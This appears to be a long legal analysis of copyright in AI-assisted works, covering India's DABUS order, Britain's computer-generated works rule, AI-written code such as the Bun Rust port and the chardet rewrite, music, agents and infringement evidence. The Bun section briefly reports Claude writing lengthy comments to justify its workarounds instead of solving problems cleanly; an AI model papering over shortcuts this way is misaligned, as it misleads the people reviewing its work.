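Unlike American law, India's Copyright Act defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who ..." (section 2(d)(vi)). Thaler argued that DABUS was this person because it had produced the final picture without a prompt or any human intervention at that stage. The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, rejected the application on 31 August 2026, but his reasoning was much more favourable to Thaler than the result.

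The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026) first holds that the picture is original. Indian law requires a minimal degree of creativity, and Pandit found it in the arrangement of forms and colours, which did not appear to copy any earlier work. He found the picture original even though nobody had consciously chosen that arrangement, because he judged originality by the picture itself and treated authorship, or who is responsible for the picture, as a separate question.

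DABUS could not be the author because it is not a legal person, but Pandit found that Thaler was the author. Thaler had built and configured the system, supplied photographs he had taken himself, chosen the text it learned from, written descriptions linking the words to the photographs, and started the process. The order says that "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work". It cites the Oscar Wilde photograph case for the idea that the author is the mastermind behind a work, and the US Copyright Office also cites that case.

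At a hearing in June, the Indian copyright office invited Thaler to name himself as the author. He refused unless the register also recognised DABUS as the generator. Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India* (2026) identifies this refusal as the reason the application failed. In the United States, by contrast, Thaler had tried to claim authorship for himself, but he raised the claim too late.

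Under the order, owning or designing a system does not make a person the author of everything it produces. The person's acts must be linked to the particular work. That seems to help someone who types prompts into Midjourney, since they are usually the only person to have done anything aimed at that picture. But Pandit relied on a long list of things Thaler had done, and an ordinary user has not built a system or trained a model, and often has not supplied any photographs.

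*India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users* (Patel, 2026) suggests that people who control the inputs and the process may be able to claim copyright, but that this is less certain for those who only prompt, select or edit. *Can the Indian Copyright Act Accommodate Fully Autonomous AI Generated Output?* (2026) similarly treats the user who works through dozens of prompts as a contested middle case. Pandit expressly declined to rule on every kind of AI-assisted work.

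Another difficulty with the order's reasoning is that a one-line prompt might be enough for copyright if the picture can be original without anyone having chosen its appearance, and its author is whoever started the process. The office could avoid that result by requiring a substantial contribution to the particular work, as parts of the order suggest, but it would then still have to decide how much contribution is enough.

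Thaler has appealed. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that the court asked the registrar to respond on 26 November 2026 and set the next hearing for March 2027. Thaler still wants DABUS named as the author, so the judge could decide the appeal without addressing people who claim authorship for themselves.

### Britain's rule for works without an author

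The United Kingdom has had a similar clause since 1988. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, the author of computer-generated writing, drama, music or art is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The Act defines a computer-generated work as one with no human author. The copyright lasts 50 years from the year the work was made, instead of the author's life plus 70 years.

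Under section 9(3), a prompter who controls very little of the picture may still get the shorter copyright, as the person who arranged for the computer to make it. Elsewhere, that prompter would normally get nothing. A prompter who controls the picture closely enough is its author in the ordinary way and doesn't need section 9(3).

The prompter may not be the one who makes the arrangements, because the company that built and runs the generator also has a claim. The leading case, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), concerned the pictures that a pool video game displayed during play. The High Court held that the game's designer had made the arrangements and the player had contributed no artistic skill. A prompter does more than a player, since a prompt describes the picture and a player is only trying to pot a ball. The game's designer had also created the images from which the game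 assembled each frame, whereas Midjourney's developers did not draw the parts of its users' pictures.

A second problem is originality. British courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, a standard they took from EU law. It is hard to see how a work that by definition has no human author could meet that standard. India's registrar avoided a similar problem by looking for originality in the picture alone, but no British appeal court has done the same.

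Because of these doubts, section 9(3) is weaker evidence for protecting AI output than its wording suggests. The British government said in a 2024 consultation that it would favour removing the protection unless people showed that it was useful. Its March 2026 report on copyright and AI proposed removing the protection while keeping copyright for works that people create with AI assistance. That change needs an Act of Parliament. British prompters would then have to show, as in the rest of Europe, that enough of the picture was their own creation.

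## Does the answer change for software, text and music?

Authorship works the same way in every medium, but people contribute different things in each. Someone directing an image generator mostly decides how a picture looks, which copyright can protect, while someone directing a coding system mostly decides what a program does, which copyright does not protect. Instructions are therefore an even weaker basis for authorship in software than in pictures. Programmers have also handed much of their work to AI. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) cites Google's report that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 25 percent in 2024, and an estimate of about half for new code in general.

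### What copyright protects in a program

US copyright law treats a program as a kind of writing. It covers the text of the code, including the names and comments the programmer chose and, where they had a real choice, how they organised the task. It does not cover methods of operation. As Duan explains in *What Is Copyrightable in Software?*, these rules conflict because code is a method of operating a computer. The Supreme Court has twice avoided resolving the conflict, most recently in *Google v. Oracle* (2021).

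Courts exclude the parts of a program that its function dictates from copyright protection. Samuelson's *The Scope of Software Copyrights Revisited* lists the doctrines they use, including merger, under which nobody can own an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea. Some AI-written code would therefore have no protection even if a person had written it, such as a line that adds 20 percent tax to a price. A parser thousands of lines long, however, leaves room for many choices.

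A long specification doesn't help much either, because it describes what the program should do and leaves the code to someone else, as Sharon Goodman's instructions did in *S.O.S. v. Payday*.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in a language called Zig, before AI coding tools existed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude, an AI made by Bun's owner, Anthropic, to translate Bun into another language, Rust, in May 2026. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the move took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Sumner was the only engineer, and at the peak he ran about 64 copies of Claude at once, some translating files while others looked for mistakes.

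Sumner would have had to read about 100 lines a minute to get through 49,000 in an eight-hour day, so he can't have read everything closely. He says he compared a lot of the new code with the old. He also made the main decisions, such as translating the whole program at once and keeping its structure. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should carry over to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which he read over. When the code came out wrong, he usually changed the instructions rather than the code. For instance, after Claude began writing long comments to excuse its workarounds, he told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

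This was skilled work, but it probably gives Sumner little copyright in the Rust code. The guide is a set of rules for translating, and copyright in the wording of a procedure does not cover the results of following it. His final check was a test suite that made more than a million checks on each main platform. Those tests gave him tight control over what the program does, but code that expressed the same functions differently would also have passed.

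The old Zig code gives Bun's owner a much better claim. Sumner wanted a translation that his team would recognise, and he prints part of one function in both languages. The two versions use similar names, check the same conditions in the same order, and contain the same comment word for word. In the Copyright Office's terms, the human-written Zig is an expressive input that remains perceptible in the output. A rival who copied the Rust version would also copy that expression, so the owner could sue over the Zig. Claude's translation adds no copyright of its own, but a person's translation might not have added much either if it were equally mechanical.

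Some of the surviving expression may not be Sumner's. Bun began as a line-for-line port of part of another project, esbuild, and the function he shows does similar work to that part, so the comment may well have come from esbuild's author. The human share will also shrink if Claude keeps working on the program. Sumner plans to rework the code gradually so that it reads more like ordinary Rust, and each round could remove more of the original. New features that Claude writes from a description are not based on any human-written code.

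### Why open-source licences need copyright

An open-source licence is a copyright owner's permission to use code on certain conditions. The Free Software Foundation Europe points out in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) that code without copyright is in the public domain, so nobody can attach licence terms to it.

Losing copyright matters more for software under copyleft licences than under permissive ones. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than keeping a notice with the code. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL and the LGPL, require people who distribute modified versions to pass on the same freedoms. Without copyright, the author of a copyleft program has no infringement claim against a company that takes the code and keeps its changes secret.

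Asay (2026), in *Artificial Code*, warns that uncopyrightable AI code could erode open source and so deprive AI systems of material they learn from. Sonali Maitra, by contrast, wants Congress to remove programs from copyright altogether and thinks open source would be better off, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Maitra on Code Without Copyright* (2026). She may be right about projects whose members share willingly, since sharing code does not require copyright. But copyleft has the most to lose, because it relies on copyright to make people share code when they otherwise would not.

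Most software projects still mix human-written and AI-generated code, which gives them some practical protection. The licence still covers the human-written lines, and Maitra acknowledges that those lines are hard to identify, so a company that wants only the unprotected code must first work out which code that is.

### The chardet rewrite

*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes a dispute that broke out in March 2026 over chardet, a Python library that detects which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim had released the library under the LGPL in 2006. Dan Blanchard, its longtime maintainer, used Claude to rewrite it and released the new version under the MIT licence. Pilgrim said Blanchard had no right to do this, because Blanchard knew the old code well and a modified version must stay under the LGPL.

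Blanchard replied that he had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. A comparison tool found almost no similarity between the versions. But the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Claude had looked at the old source at one point, and that its training data surely included chardet. Similarity scores can also be misleading, because a translation into another language would score low but still derive from the original.

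Even so, Blanchard seems to have the stronger argument so far. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that nobody he knew of had identified copyrightable expression from the old code in the new version. Claude had access to the old code and so could have copied it, but Pilgrim would still have to show what it copied.

Even if Blanchard won that argument, he might not have a copyright to license. "I did not write the code by hand", he said, though he was closely involved in designing and reviewing it. Copyright in Bun's Rust code can rest on the human expression that survived translation. If less of the old chardet survives in the new one, Blanchard is safer from Pilgrim but has less human-written code to support a new copyright. He could claim any design documents he wrote, and perhaps some of the code's arrangement.

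A reader commenting on Corbet's article pointed out that this hardly matters for a permissive licence. It would matter much more to a company that rewrote a free program this way and tried to sell licences to the result. Corbet reported no lawsuit and expected the change to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers.

AI rewrites of commercial products raise the same problem. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes a developer, Brandon Thomas, who reportedly used Claude to build free versions of seven Adobe programs. It is unclear how much of the code Thomas directed, and therefore how much of it he could license.

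### Anthropic's leaked code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool. Copies soon appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. US law lets copyright owners ask a website to remove copies without going to court first. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reports that Anthropic's request temporarily disabled 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate copies of material Anthropic had made public. Within hours, the company narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies.

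GitHub tells people in its *DMCA Takedown Policy* to confirm that they own the copyright before they send a notice. This requirement was awkward for Anthropic because its staff had reportedly used Claude Code to write around 90 percent of the tool's own code. In *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, Ball (2026) asks whether such code can be copyrighted at all.

Copyright very likely protects some of the code. If people wrote the other 10 percent, they wrote about 51,000 lines, and anyone who reposted the whole program copied those lines. A rewrite is harder to stop. The developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the tool in Python overnight, and that version was still online at the end of April. No court has examined Anthropic's claim, and Ball suggests that the company may prefer to avoid a ruling.

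The Ninth Circuit has ruled on AI-written code without needing to decide who owns it. Programmers suing over GitHub's Copilot complained that it left out their copyright notices, not that its output infringed their copyright (EFF, 2025). According to Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove*, the court held that Copilot creates new code rather than copies with the notices removed. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* says that no court has yet applied the human authorship requirement to the output of a coding tool.

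### Is software copyright over?

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, thinks it may be. The abstract of his paper "The End of Software Copyright", reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Lemley on the End of Software Copyright* (2026), says that AI-generated code is "uncopyrightable regardless of how it is made". Lemley considers three possibilities:

1. The tool reproduces someone's proprietary code. The user then loses protection even for original parts that are mixed with the infringing ones.
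2. The tool reproduces open-source code. Most of those licences, he says, then require the user to open their own code to copying, even if they didn't know it was there.
3. The tool produces new code, which has no copyright because a machine wrote it.

The third possibility is the most important because it covers all output that copies nothing. It holds for code that a person requested and accepted unchanged. But a program can also contain code a person wrote, edited or arranged, and Bun shows that human expression can survive even when a machine has rewritten every line. The second possibility doesn't show that the code lacks copyright, because copyleft works only if copyright exists, and permissive licences don't force anyone to open their code.

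Lemley's claim about the direction of change is better supported. If AI writes most new code and people edit little of it, the protected part of a typical program will shrink each year. He doesn't expect this to end the software industry, and he thinks proprietary software will probably survive too. Companies can keep source code secret, and many customers pay for a service that runs on the company's own computers.

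### Who wrote the first draft?

Text differs from pictures because a person's own sentences can pass unchanged from the prompt into the output. Two identical paragraphs could therefore have different copyrights, depending on whether the person or the model wrote the first draft. If a person writes a 100-word paragraph and a model replaces 30 of the words, the person still owns the expression in what remains. If the model writes the paragraph and the person replaces 30 words, the person owns at most those changes, and only if they are creative enough.

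According to Copyright Alliance, the Copyright Office favours people who start with their own work because it accepted the argument that they can foresee a limited range of results, whereas a prompt leads from "an unknown starting point". A model asked to tighten a letter, for example, will usually return a recognisable version of it. If the model replaces every sentence, the writer may keep only the order of the points and a few examples.

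Someone who revises a model's draft can claim copyright only in what they changed or rearranged, and the registration of Elisa Shupe's novel covered even less.

An outline falls between a prompt and a draft. "A detective discovers that her sister is the thief" is an idea, and a model that turns it into a novel supplies nearly all the expression. A ten-page outline that settles the characters, the scenes and the order of the clues contains much more of the writer's own expression. Since copyright in fiction extends beyond exact wording, the writer of that outline could plausibly own the copyright in the detailed story but not in the model's sentences.

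Although the Office might call the outline a long prompt, a reader could compare it with the novel and find the same scenes in the same order, much as the Office could see Kris Kashtanova's drawing in "Rose Enigma". The argument is weaker for non-fiction, because an outline for an article on bridges, for example, is mostly topics and facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

### Words, tunes and recordings

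Music is easier to divide, because a song has separable parts. One copyright covers the composition, meaning the tune and any words written for it, and another covers the recording. A person can contribute to one part and have no claim to the others. If the Office applies its rules for other AI-assisted works, the usual cases should come out like this:

| What the person supplies | Words | Tune | Recording |
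|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics, which the generator sets to music and sings | Theirs | No copyright | No copyright |
| A hummed melody, which the generator turns into an instrumental track | None | Theirs, as far as listeners can still hear it | No copyright, unless some of their own performance remains |
| A prompt for "a sad country song about a flood" | No copyright | No copyright | No copyright |

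The lyricist in the first row would claim the lyrics on the registration form and exclude the generated music. Music Business Worldwide's *Can AI-generated content be copyrighted?* gives an example that closely matches the second row, in which a musician gives the AI a melody and it adds instruments and a backbeat. The musician owns the melody but not the additions. A melody of a few common notes might be too little to protect. If the generator changed the melody beyond recognition, the musician would have no better claim to the track than Ankit Sahni had to "Suryast".

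The Randy Travis recording belongs in none of these rows, because it started from a human singer's performance.

The split affects royalties. A singer who records the first row's lyrics with a new tune needs the lyricist's permission, but a band that plays the generated tune without the words does not. A streaming service could still agree to pay for the whole track, since contracts can cover music that copyright does not. But the uploader could not use copyright to stop others from uploading the tune.

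No lawsuit over dividing royalties for a partly AI-generated song had surfaced by early December. The music industry has been suing over AI training instead. Loughborough University's *November Copyright Reads (2026)*, for example, lists a Reuters story about owners of Elvis and Eminem copyrights suing Suno, the maker of a song generator.

### When one instruction starts thousands of choices

An AI agent carries out a long task in many steps, most of which it chooses itself. Fenwick's *When Code Writes Itself* gives the example of an engineer who describes an app in a few words and receives a working program without helping to design or debug it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic's Boris Cherny be the one most responsible for killing copyrights* (2026) reports that Cherny, who created Claude Code, has written loops in which Claude works out what to write next.

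Under the control test, the engineer with the app is clearly not the author, because the engineer's few words conveyed only an idea and the agent determined the expression. Jason Allen wrote all 624 of his prompts himself. In an agent's run, the system writes most of the instructions, as when one copy of Claude told another what to fix in Bun, so a high number of prompts doesn't show how much the person contributed.

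The test is harder to apply when a person steps in occasionally. Sumner could affect thousands of lines by changing one instruction, but he was usually changing how Claude worked, not choosing the lines. A person who writes such a loop by hand owns the loop's text. That person might try to claim the output too, under the older cases about programs that do "the lion's share of the work", but the model does that work, not the loop.

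An agent that can fill in more details on its own needs fewer instructions, so its users may have less control over the work than Allen had. They can still get copyright by starting with their own manuscript, melody or code, or by reworking the result.

In *Vibe Coding Authorship*, Edward Lee (2026) considers people who describe the program they want and let AI write the code. He argues that copyright based on their selection and arrangement would be thin. If that proves inadequate, he suggests that Congress create a separate right, lasting three years for registered programs and one year for others. He hopes that rewarding human involvement this way would encourage companies to employ people instead of automating everything. Thin copyright alone would give companies little reason to do so, since a rival could have another AI agent rewrite the program, as Jin did with the core of Claude Code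 in one night.

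## How is the human contribution proved when someone sues for copying?

Most disputes over who owns an AI-assisted work will probably come up in suits against alleged copiers. A defendant facing damages has a much stronger reason than a Copyright Office examiner to find out who made which part of the work. The defendant can also demand the plaintiff's files and question the plaintiff under oath.

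### Registration or refusal comes first

Under section 411(a) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a US work can't sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that applying isn't enough. Judges enforce this even against artists who plainly made their own work. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Case Update Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) describes a suit by three artists against the company behind Stable Diffusion. The judge dismissed the copyright claims of Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz because neither claimed to have registered any work. The third artist, Sarah Andersen, had registered some of hers and could continue with her main claim.

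An applicant who sues after being refused registration has no certificate to rely on and must notify the Register of Copyrights, who may join the case to argue that the work doesn't qualify. A foreign artist may not have a certificate either, since section 411(a) applies only to US works.

### What does the certificate prove?

The plaintiff has to prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. Under section 410(c), if the owner registered the work before publishing it or within five years afterwards, the court presumes that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate, including ownership, are true, unless the defendant produces evidence against them. If the owner registered later, the judge decides how much weight to give the certificate.

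The presumption covers only what the applicant claimed, and the certificate is weak evidence of who made even those parts. The U.S. Copyright Office generally accepts the facts in an application unless the Office's records or other material in the application contradicts them, according to its *Response of the Register of Copyrights to Request* (2026), filed in a dispute over house plans.

The defendant still needs evidence that the plaintiff used AI, such as a social media post in which the artist discusses prompts or an answer the artist gives under questioning. A picture that merely looks AI-generated probably won't be enough.

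The law is less clear once the defendant has shown that the plaintiff used AI. The closest guide may be *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, a 2023 software case in the Federal Circuit. The defendant produced evidence that parts of SAS's program were not protectable, and the trial judge then required SAS to identify the parts that were. SAS did not separate the protectable parts from the rest, and it lost. If other courts treat AI-assisted works the same way, an artist who can't say which parts of a picture they made could lose even though they certainly made some of it.

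The plaintiff must also prove copying. Two people who give the same generator similar prompts may get similar pictures, so a defendant who claims to have made a picture independently will sometimes be telling the truth.

### Filtering out what the system made

Courts generally exclude unprotected material when they decide whether one work is too similar to another. The Tenth Circuit uses abstraction-filtration-comparison, a method developed for software. The court breaks the work into parts, removes the unprotected ones, and compares what remains.

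Suppose an illustrator draws a lighthouse keeper in a long coat, leaning into the wind, and has a generator paint cliffs and a stormy sky around her. A rival then sells a poster with the same cliffs and sky and a very similar keeper. A court could proceed like this:

1. It lists what the two pictures share, which is the cliffs, the sky, and the keeper's pose and coat.
2. It removes the idea of a lighthouse keeper in a storm, any stock details, and the cliffs and sky that the generator supplied.
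3. It compares what remains, mainly the particular lines of the figure and the coat, with the rival's keeper.

The illustrator would probably win. She would probably lose if the rival had taken only the cliffs and sky, because none of her own work would remain to compare. She might also lose against the first rival if she had thrown away her drawing, since the rival could argue that the generator had supplied the keeper too, and the finished picture might not disprove that.

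### When does hiding AI use undo a registration?

Under section 411(b), a certificate containing false information still counts unless the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Register would likely have refused registration had she known the truth. When a defendant raises a plausible challenge on these grounds, the judge must ask the Register whether she would likely have refused.

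The Supreme Court explained the first condition in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric design company, had registered 31 designs in one application. The rules allowed this only if it had first published the designs together, but it had reserved some of them for particular customers. After a jury found that H&M had copied one of the designs, H&M argued that the registration was invalid because Unicolors knew when and how it had released its designs. The Court ruled for Unicolors by six votes to three. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that an applicant who misunderstands the law lacks the required knowledge, just like one who gets the facts wrong. He added that courts need not believe every claim of ignorance, and that an applicant who deliberately avoids learning the rule may count as knowing it.

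This should protect an illustrator who registered a picture in 2022, before the Office published its guidance on AI, and didn't realise she had to exclude anything. It should also protect someone who honestly judged a few generated objects in a large painting to be de minimis. An applicant who read the guidance and didn't disclose the AI material, in order to get a broader certificate, has no such excuse.

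The hardest case is someone who knows the Office's rule about prompts but sincerely thinks it is wrong. They could say they named themselves as the author because they believed they were. But they knew the Office wanted the generated material excluded, and a judge could reasonably decide that knowledge was enough. They would be much safer disclosing the AI use and then contesting a refusal.

The house-plan dispute, *Havrilesko v. Petry Home Builders*, shows how a referral to the Register works. Jon Havrilesko sued several builders in Illinois for using his plans without permission. They answered that he had based the plans on drawings one builder owned and had given him to modify. He said he had created the plans from scratch. In January 2026 the judge found the builders' allegation strong enough to refer, and in February he asked the Register about 18 registrations covering nine plans.

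The Register replied on 13 April without deciding who was telling the truth. The U.S. Copyright Office said that if the builders were right, it would not have registered the claims as filed and would first have asked Havrilesko to exclude the older material. But it would still accept supplementary registrations from him to correct the record, and these would leave the original certificates and their dates in place.

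Undisclosed AI material would very likely get the same answer, since the Office requires applicants to exclude both kinds. The dispute would then be mostly about what the applicant knew. An honest applicant can fix the mistake with a supplementary registration, but that doesn't change what they knew when they first applied.

The Register's answers also show which facts don't matter. In a dispute over 22 registrations for artwork in the mobile game Melon Sandbox, the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) told a California court that it would have refused them if the claimant had owned no rights on the day it applied. The Office called the claimant's licensing deals and its similar dealings with other companies "extraneous". A defendant in an AI case should therefore focus on what was in the work when the plaintiff applied.

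The copyright in what the person made survives the loss of a registration. The owner can apply again with a proper disclaimer, but may have to start the suit over. The owner also generally can't get statutory damages or lawyers' fees for copying that began before the new registration. According to Finnegan, the Copyright Office can also cancel a registration on its own initiative.

An honest mistake in the application, however, protects only the registration certificate. If a court decides that a generator produced the sky in an illustration, the illustrator has no copyright in the sky, even if she claimed it in good faith.

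### Has a defendant tried this over AI?

By early December, no US suit from 2025 or 2026 had surfaced in which a defendant attacked a registration because the plaintiff had used AI. Jason Allen and Ankit Sahni are both suing the Copyright Office, not an alleged copier. Sahni filed his case, which is over "Suryast" and is described by Frankfurt Kurnit, in California on 8 May 2026.

The closest example is a dispute over Tung Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden drum with a face, human limbs and a baseball bat. The character is one of the "Italian brainrot" memes, which are AI-generated and popular with children, and it appears in the Roblox game Steal a Brainrot. Mementum, a French company that represents the character's Indonesian creator, asked the game's makers to negotiate a licence. The makers instead sued in November 2025, asking a California federal court to declare that the character has no copyright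 because AI generated it.

Mementum had not tried to register the character in the United States, so there is no registration certificate to challenge. WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports that the creator, known online as Noxa, made the character in 15 minutes with seven prompts. Mementum published some of the prompts in July, in a separate European trademark dispute. GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur* (2026) quotes four, including "draw a pentungan sahur with a face and legs" and "a patrol pentungan with a single human leg". (A pentungan, or kentongan, is a drum that wakes people for the meal before the Ramadan fast.) The quoted prompts support Noxa's claim to the idea of a drum with a face and legs. But they don't specify what the face looks like, and one asks for a single leg, while the finished character has two.

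Mementum's law firm, Greenberg Glusker, says copyright can protect the characters, but Mementum has avoided a ruling on the point. In April it countersued for trademark infringement. In June it promised not to sue the game's makers for copyright infringement over specified uses of the characters, then asked the judge to dismiss the copyright dispute as moot. The Supreme Court held in *Already v. Nike* (2013) that a broad enough promise not to sue can make a case moot. The judge was due to hear both sides' motions on 23 September, but no ruling had surfaced by early December.

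Mementum has good reason to be cautious. It can earn licence fees while the question is open, as it has from the maker of Fortnite, and an American ruling that nobody owns the character would make licences harder to sell. Other owners of AI-generated material may be cautious for the same reason, which would delay the first clear ruling.

### "AI could have made it"

But a court has rejected a different defence based on AI. Nick Vedros, a commercial photographer, took a picture of a dog with its front paws on a scale. Sterling Group, which sells puppies, put the whole photograph at the top of a blog post about overweight dogs. Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for* explains that Sterling claimed fair use, arguing in part that copying the photograph had not harmed its market value because AI could have generated a similar one.

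Chief Judge Matthew Brann ruled for Vedros on 14 May 2026. He observed that Sterling could also have photographed its own dogs. If copyright protected only works that no person or machine could recreate, it would protect almost nothing. He wrote that accepting the argument "would destroy the foundations of copyright law" (quoted in PetaPixel, *'AI Could Have Made It,' Blogger Claims After Photographer Sues*, 2026).

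Nobody suggested that Vedros had used AI, though Brann noted that doing so would have affected the copyright. Copyright depends on who made the picture at issue, so it doesn't matter that someone else could have made a similar one. *Vedros* therefore protects photographers and painters against that objection, but it doesn't help a plaintiff whose own picture came from a generator.

### What records can show, and how they mislead

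Reed Smith's *DOJ files SCOTUS brief opposing Thaler's bid* advises businesses to design their work to capture evidence of people's expressive choices. Different kinds of records can help prove different parts of the human contribution.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt history | What the person asked for, and how the requests changed | The person may have deleted some attempts, and the words don't show what the system added |
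| Intermediate versions | Which features appeared or changed at each step | Someone may have generated a whole new section between two saved versions |
| Layered image file | Which elements someone added separately | A layer can contain pasted AI output |
| Earlier sketch or photograph | Shapes and arrangements that existed before the system ran | Someone can trace or generate a "sketch" from the finished picture |
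| Screen recording | What the person did, in order | It covers only the sessions they chose to record |

Several records together are much more persuasive than any one alone. If a sketch shows a raised hand, the first output shows it lowered, and the person then writes a prompt to raise it, the three together are good evidence that the person wanted that pose. By contrast, the before-and-after versions of Allen's picture show what he added in Photoshop, but not how much of the first image came from his prompts.

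Records that someone else holds are harder for a claimant to fake. A defendant can ask the court to order an AI company to produce its logs, though the company may have deleted them. A claimant who kept the prompt, seed and settings can try to generate the picture again, as Li did in Beijing. That works only while the same version of the model is available, and repeating a picture doesn't prove that the claimant controlled how it looked.

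Before a jury sees a record in federal court, the side offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine. The other side can then challenge it. Someone who deletes logs after a lawsuit becomes likely risks a penalty from the court.

Older ways of proving authorship work less well when an artist may have used an AI generator. In 1986, when Margaret Keane and her former husband both claimed to have painted her pictures of big-eyed children, a federal judge in Honolulu told them each to paint one in court. She finished hers in 53 minutes, and he declined, saying his shoulder hurt. A similar demonstration could show a jury that an illustrator can draw, but not whether she used a generator for the picture in dispute, and the finished image often won't reveal that either.

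Complete records can also hurt the person who kept them, because they show what the system contributed. An artist may want to keep prompts secret for commercial reasons, but a judge can usually protect them by limiting who sees them. Allen's worry that revealing his prompts would be like explaining a magic trick is therefore a poor reason to withhold them in an infringement suit.

### Why the provider's terms don't settle ownership

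Many AI companies promise in their terms of service that the user owns the output. OpenAI's terms, for example, have assigned the user whatever interest, if any, the company has in the output, which stops the company from claiming it later. But if neither the company nor the user authored the output, there is no copyright to transfer. Reed Smith warns that a contract can't turn a nonhuman system into an author.

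A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a design agency promises a client not to reuse a generated logo, the client can sue the agency for breaking that promise, but can't use the contract against a stranger who copies the logo from the client's website. The client can also require the agency to disclose which parts it generated and to hand over its working files, which would help in a later suit over the human-made parts.

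Courts have not settled how far a seller can use standard terms to replace a missing copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that limited what buyers could do with telephone listings on a disc, even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. But in 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim by Genius, a website that displayed song lyrics it did not own and accused Google of copying them in breach of its terms. The court held that federal copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was in effect trying to enforce a right against copying. A company selling generated pictures under similar terms could face the same objection.

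Trade secret law doesn't require an author. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This can cover AI-written source code on a company's servers, a set of prompts, or an unreleased design, and the owner can sue an employee who takes such material to a competitor. It doesn't stop a competitor from developing the same thing independently or from taking apart a product it lawfully bought. It also doesn't protect a generated poster once the owner puts it on sale, because the poster is no longer secret.

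## Which test should courts adopt?

Courts should ask which features of the finished work the person determined, and protect those features whether the person used a brush or a prompt. This is the Copyright Office's control test without its finding that prompts alone generally give too little control. Scholars have proposed several other tests, and applying them all to one picture shows where they differ.

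Suppose an illustrator writes a 60-word prompt for a picture of a night market in a flooded street. She asks for a girl in a yellow raincoat selling lanterns from a rowing boat, an old man leaning out of a window on the left, blue light, and the look of ink and watercolour. She generates 200 pictures and picks one. Then she marks three regions and has the system regenerate each from a new prompt, which turns a dog into a heron, adds a balcony and hides the moon behind a cloud. Finally, she repaints by hand the girl and the lanterns, which take up a fifth of the picture.

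Under every test, she has copyright in what she painted by hand, as long as she did more than trace what was already there. The tests differ on whether she also has copyright in the other four-fifths of the work.

### Conception and execution

*Authors and Machines* (Ginsburg and Budiardjo, 2019) is the most careful defence of a control test, though it predates ChatGPT and Midjourney. It argues that an author must both conceive a work and execute it. In their account, conceiving a work means forming a detailed creative plan, not just a general idea. Executing it means giving the plan physical form, or controlling how an assistant or a machine does so. In *The Little Prince*, for example, a boy asks a stranded pilot to draw him a sheep. The pilot, not the boy, is the author of the drawing because he decides what the sheep looks like.

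Execution is the harder requirement for people who use generators. A photographer meets it by operating the camera, since two people with identical cameras and the same picture in mind will still take different photographs. But two people who give a machine the same instruction will get the same result, unless its designer made the results vary at random. On this view, users who only give instructions influence what the machine depicts but not how it makes the picture. Ginsburg and Budiardjo therefore think someone who pastes an article into Google Translate is not the author of the translation.

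They also discuss Paul, a robot that sketches whoever sits in front of it in the style of the artist who built it. The person who positions the sitter is the sole author of the sketch, even though the style is the artist's. If Paul worked from uploaded photographs instead, its sketches might have no author. This distinction is hard to defend when users upload photographs they took themselves, because they have made the same choices about pose and distance as someone who positions a sitter. It would be simpler to ask whether those choices are visible in the sketch.

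Ginsburg and Budiardjo call a work "authorless" when neither the machine's designer nor its user has done enough to be an author. Tushnet (in a 2018 blog post about their paper, *Jane C. Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, Authors and Machines*) would probably reach that conclusion sooner than they do. *Can Machines Be Authors* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2019) states the view that once the machine makes the relevant choices, its output belongs to the public domain.

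More recent scholarship also relies on older cases. Buteau's *AI Authorship Has Been Here Before* summarises a 2026 law review article by Zvi Rosen, who treats generative AI as "mediated authorship", in which something stands between the creator and the work. Calling the problem old makes a special rule for AI less attractive, but courts would still have to decide how much the person must do.

### A minimum of creativity

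Edward Lee proposes a much less demanding test in his 2024 article *Prompting Progress*. He argues that a person is an author if they contribute a minimum of creativity to making the work, and that selecting or arranging its elements can be enough. Many detailed prompts would pass this test, but the single word "love", which Lee tried as a prompt in Midjourney, would not.

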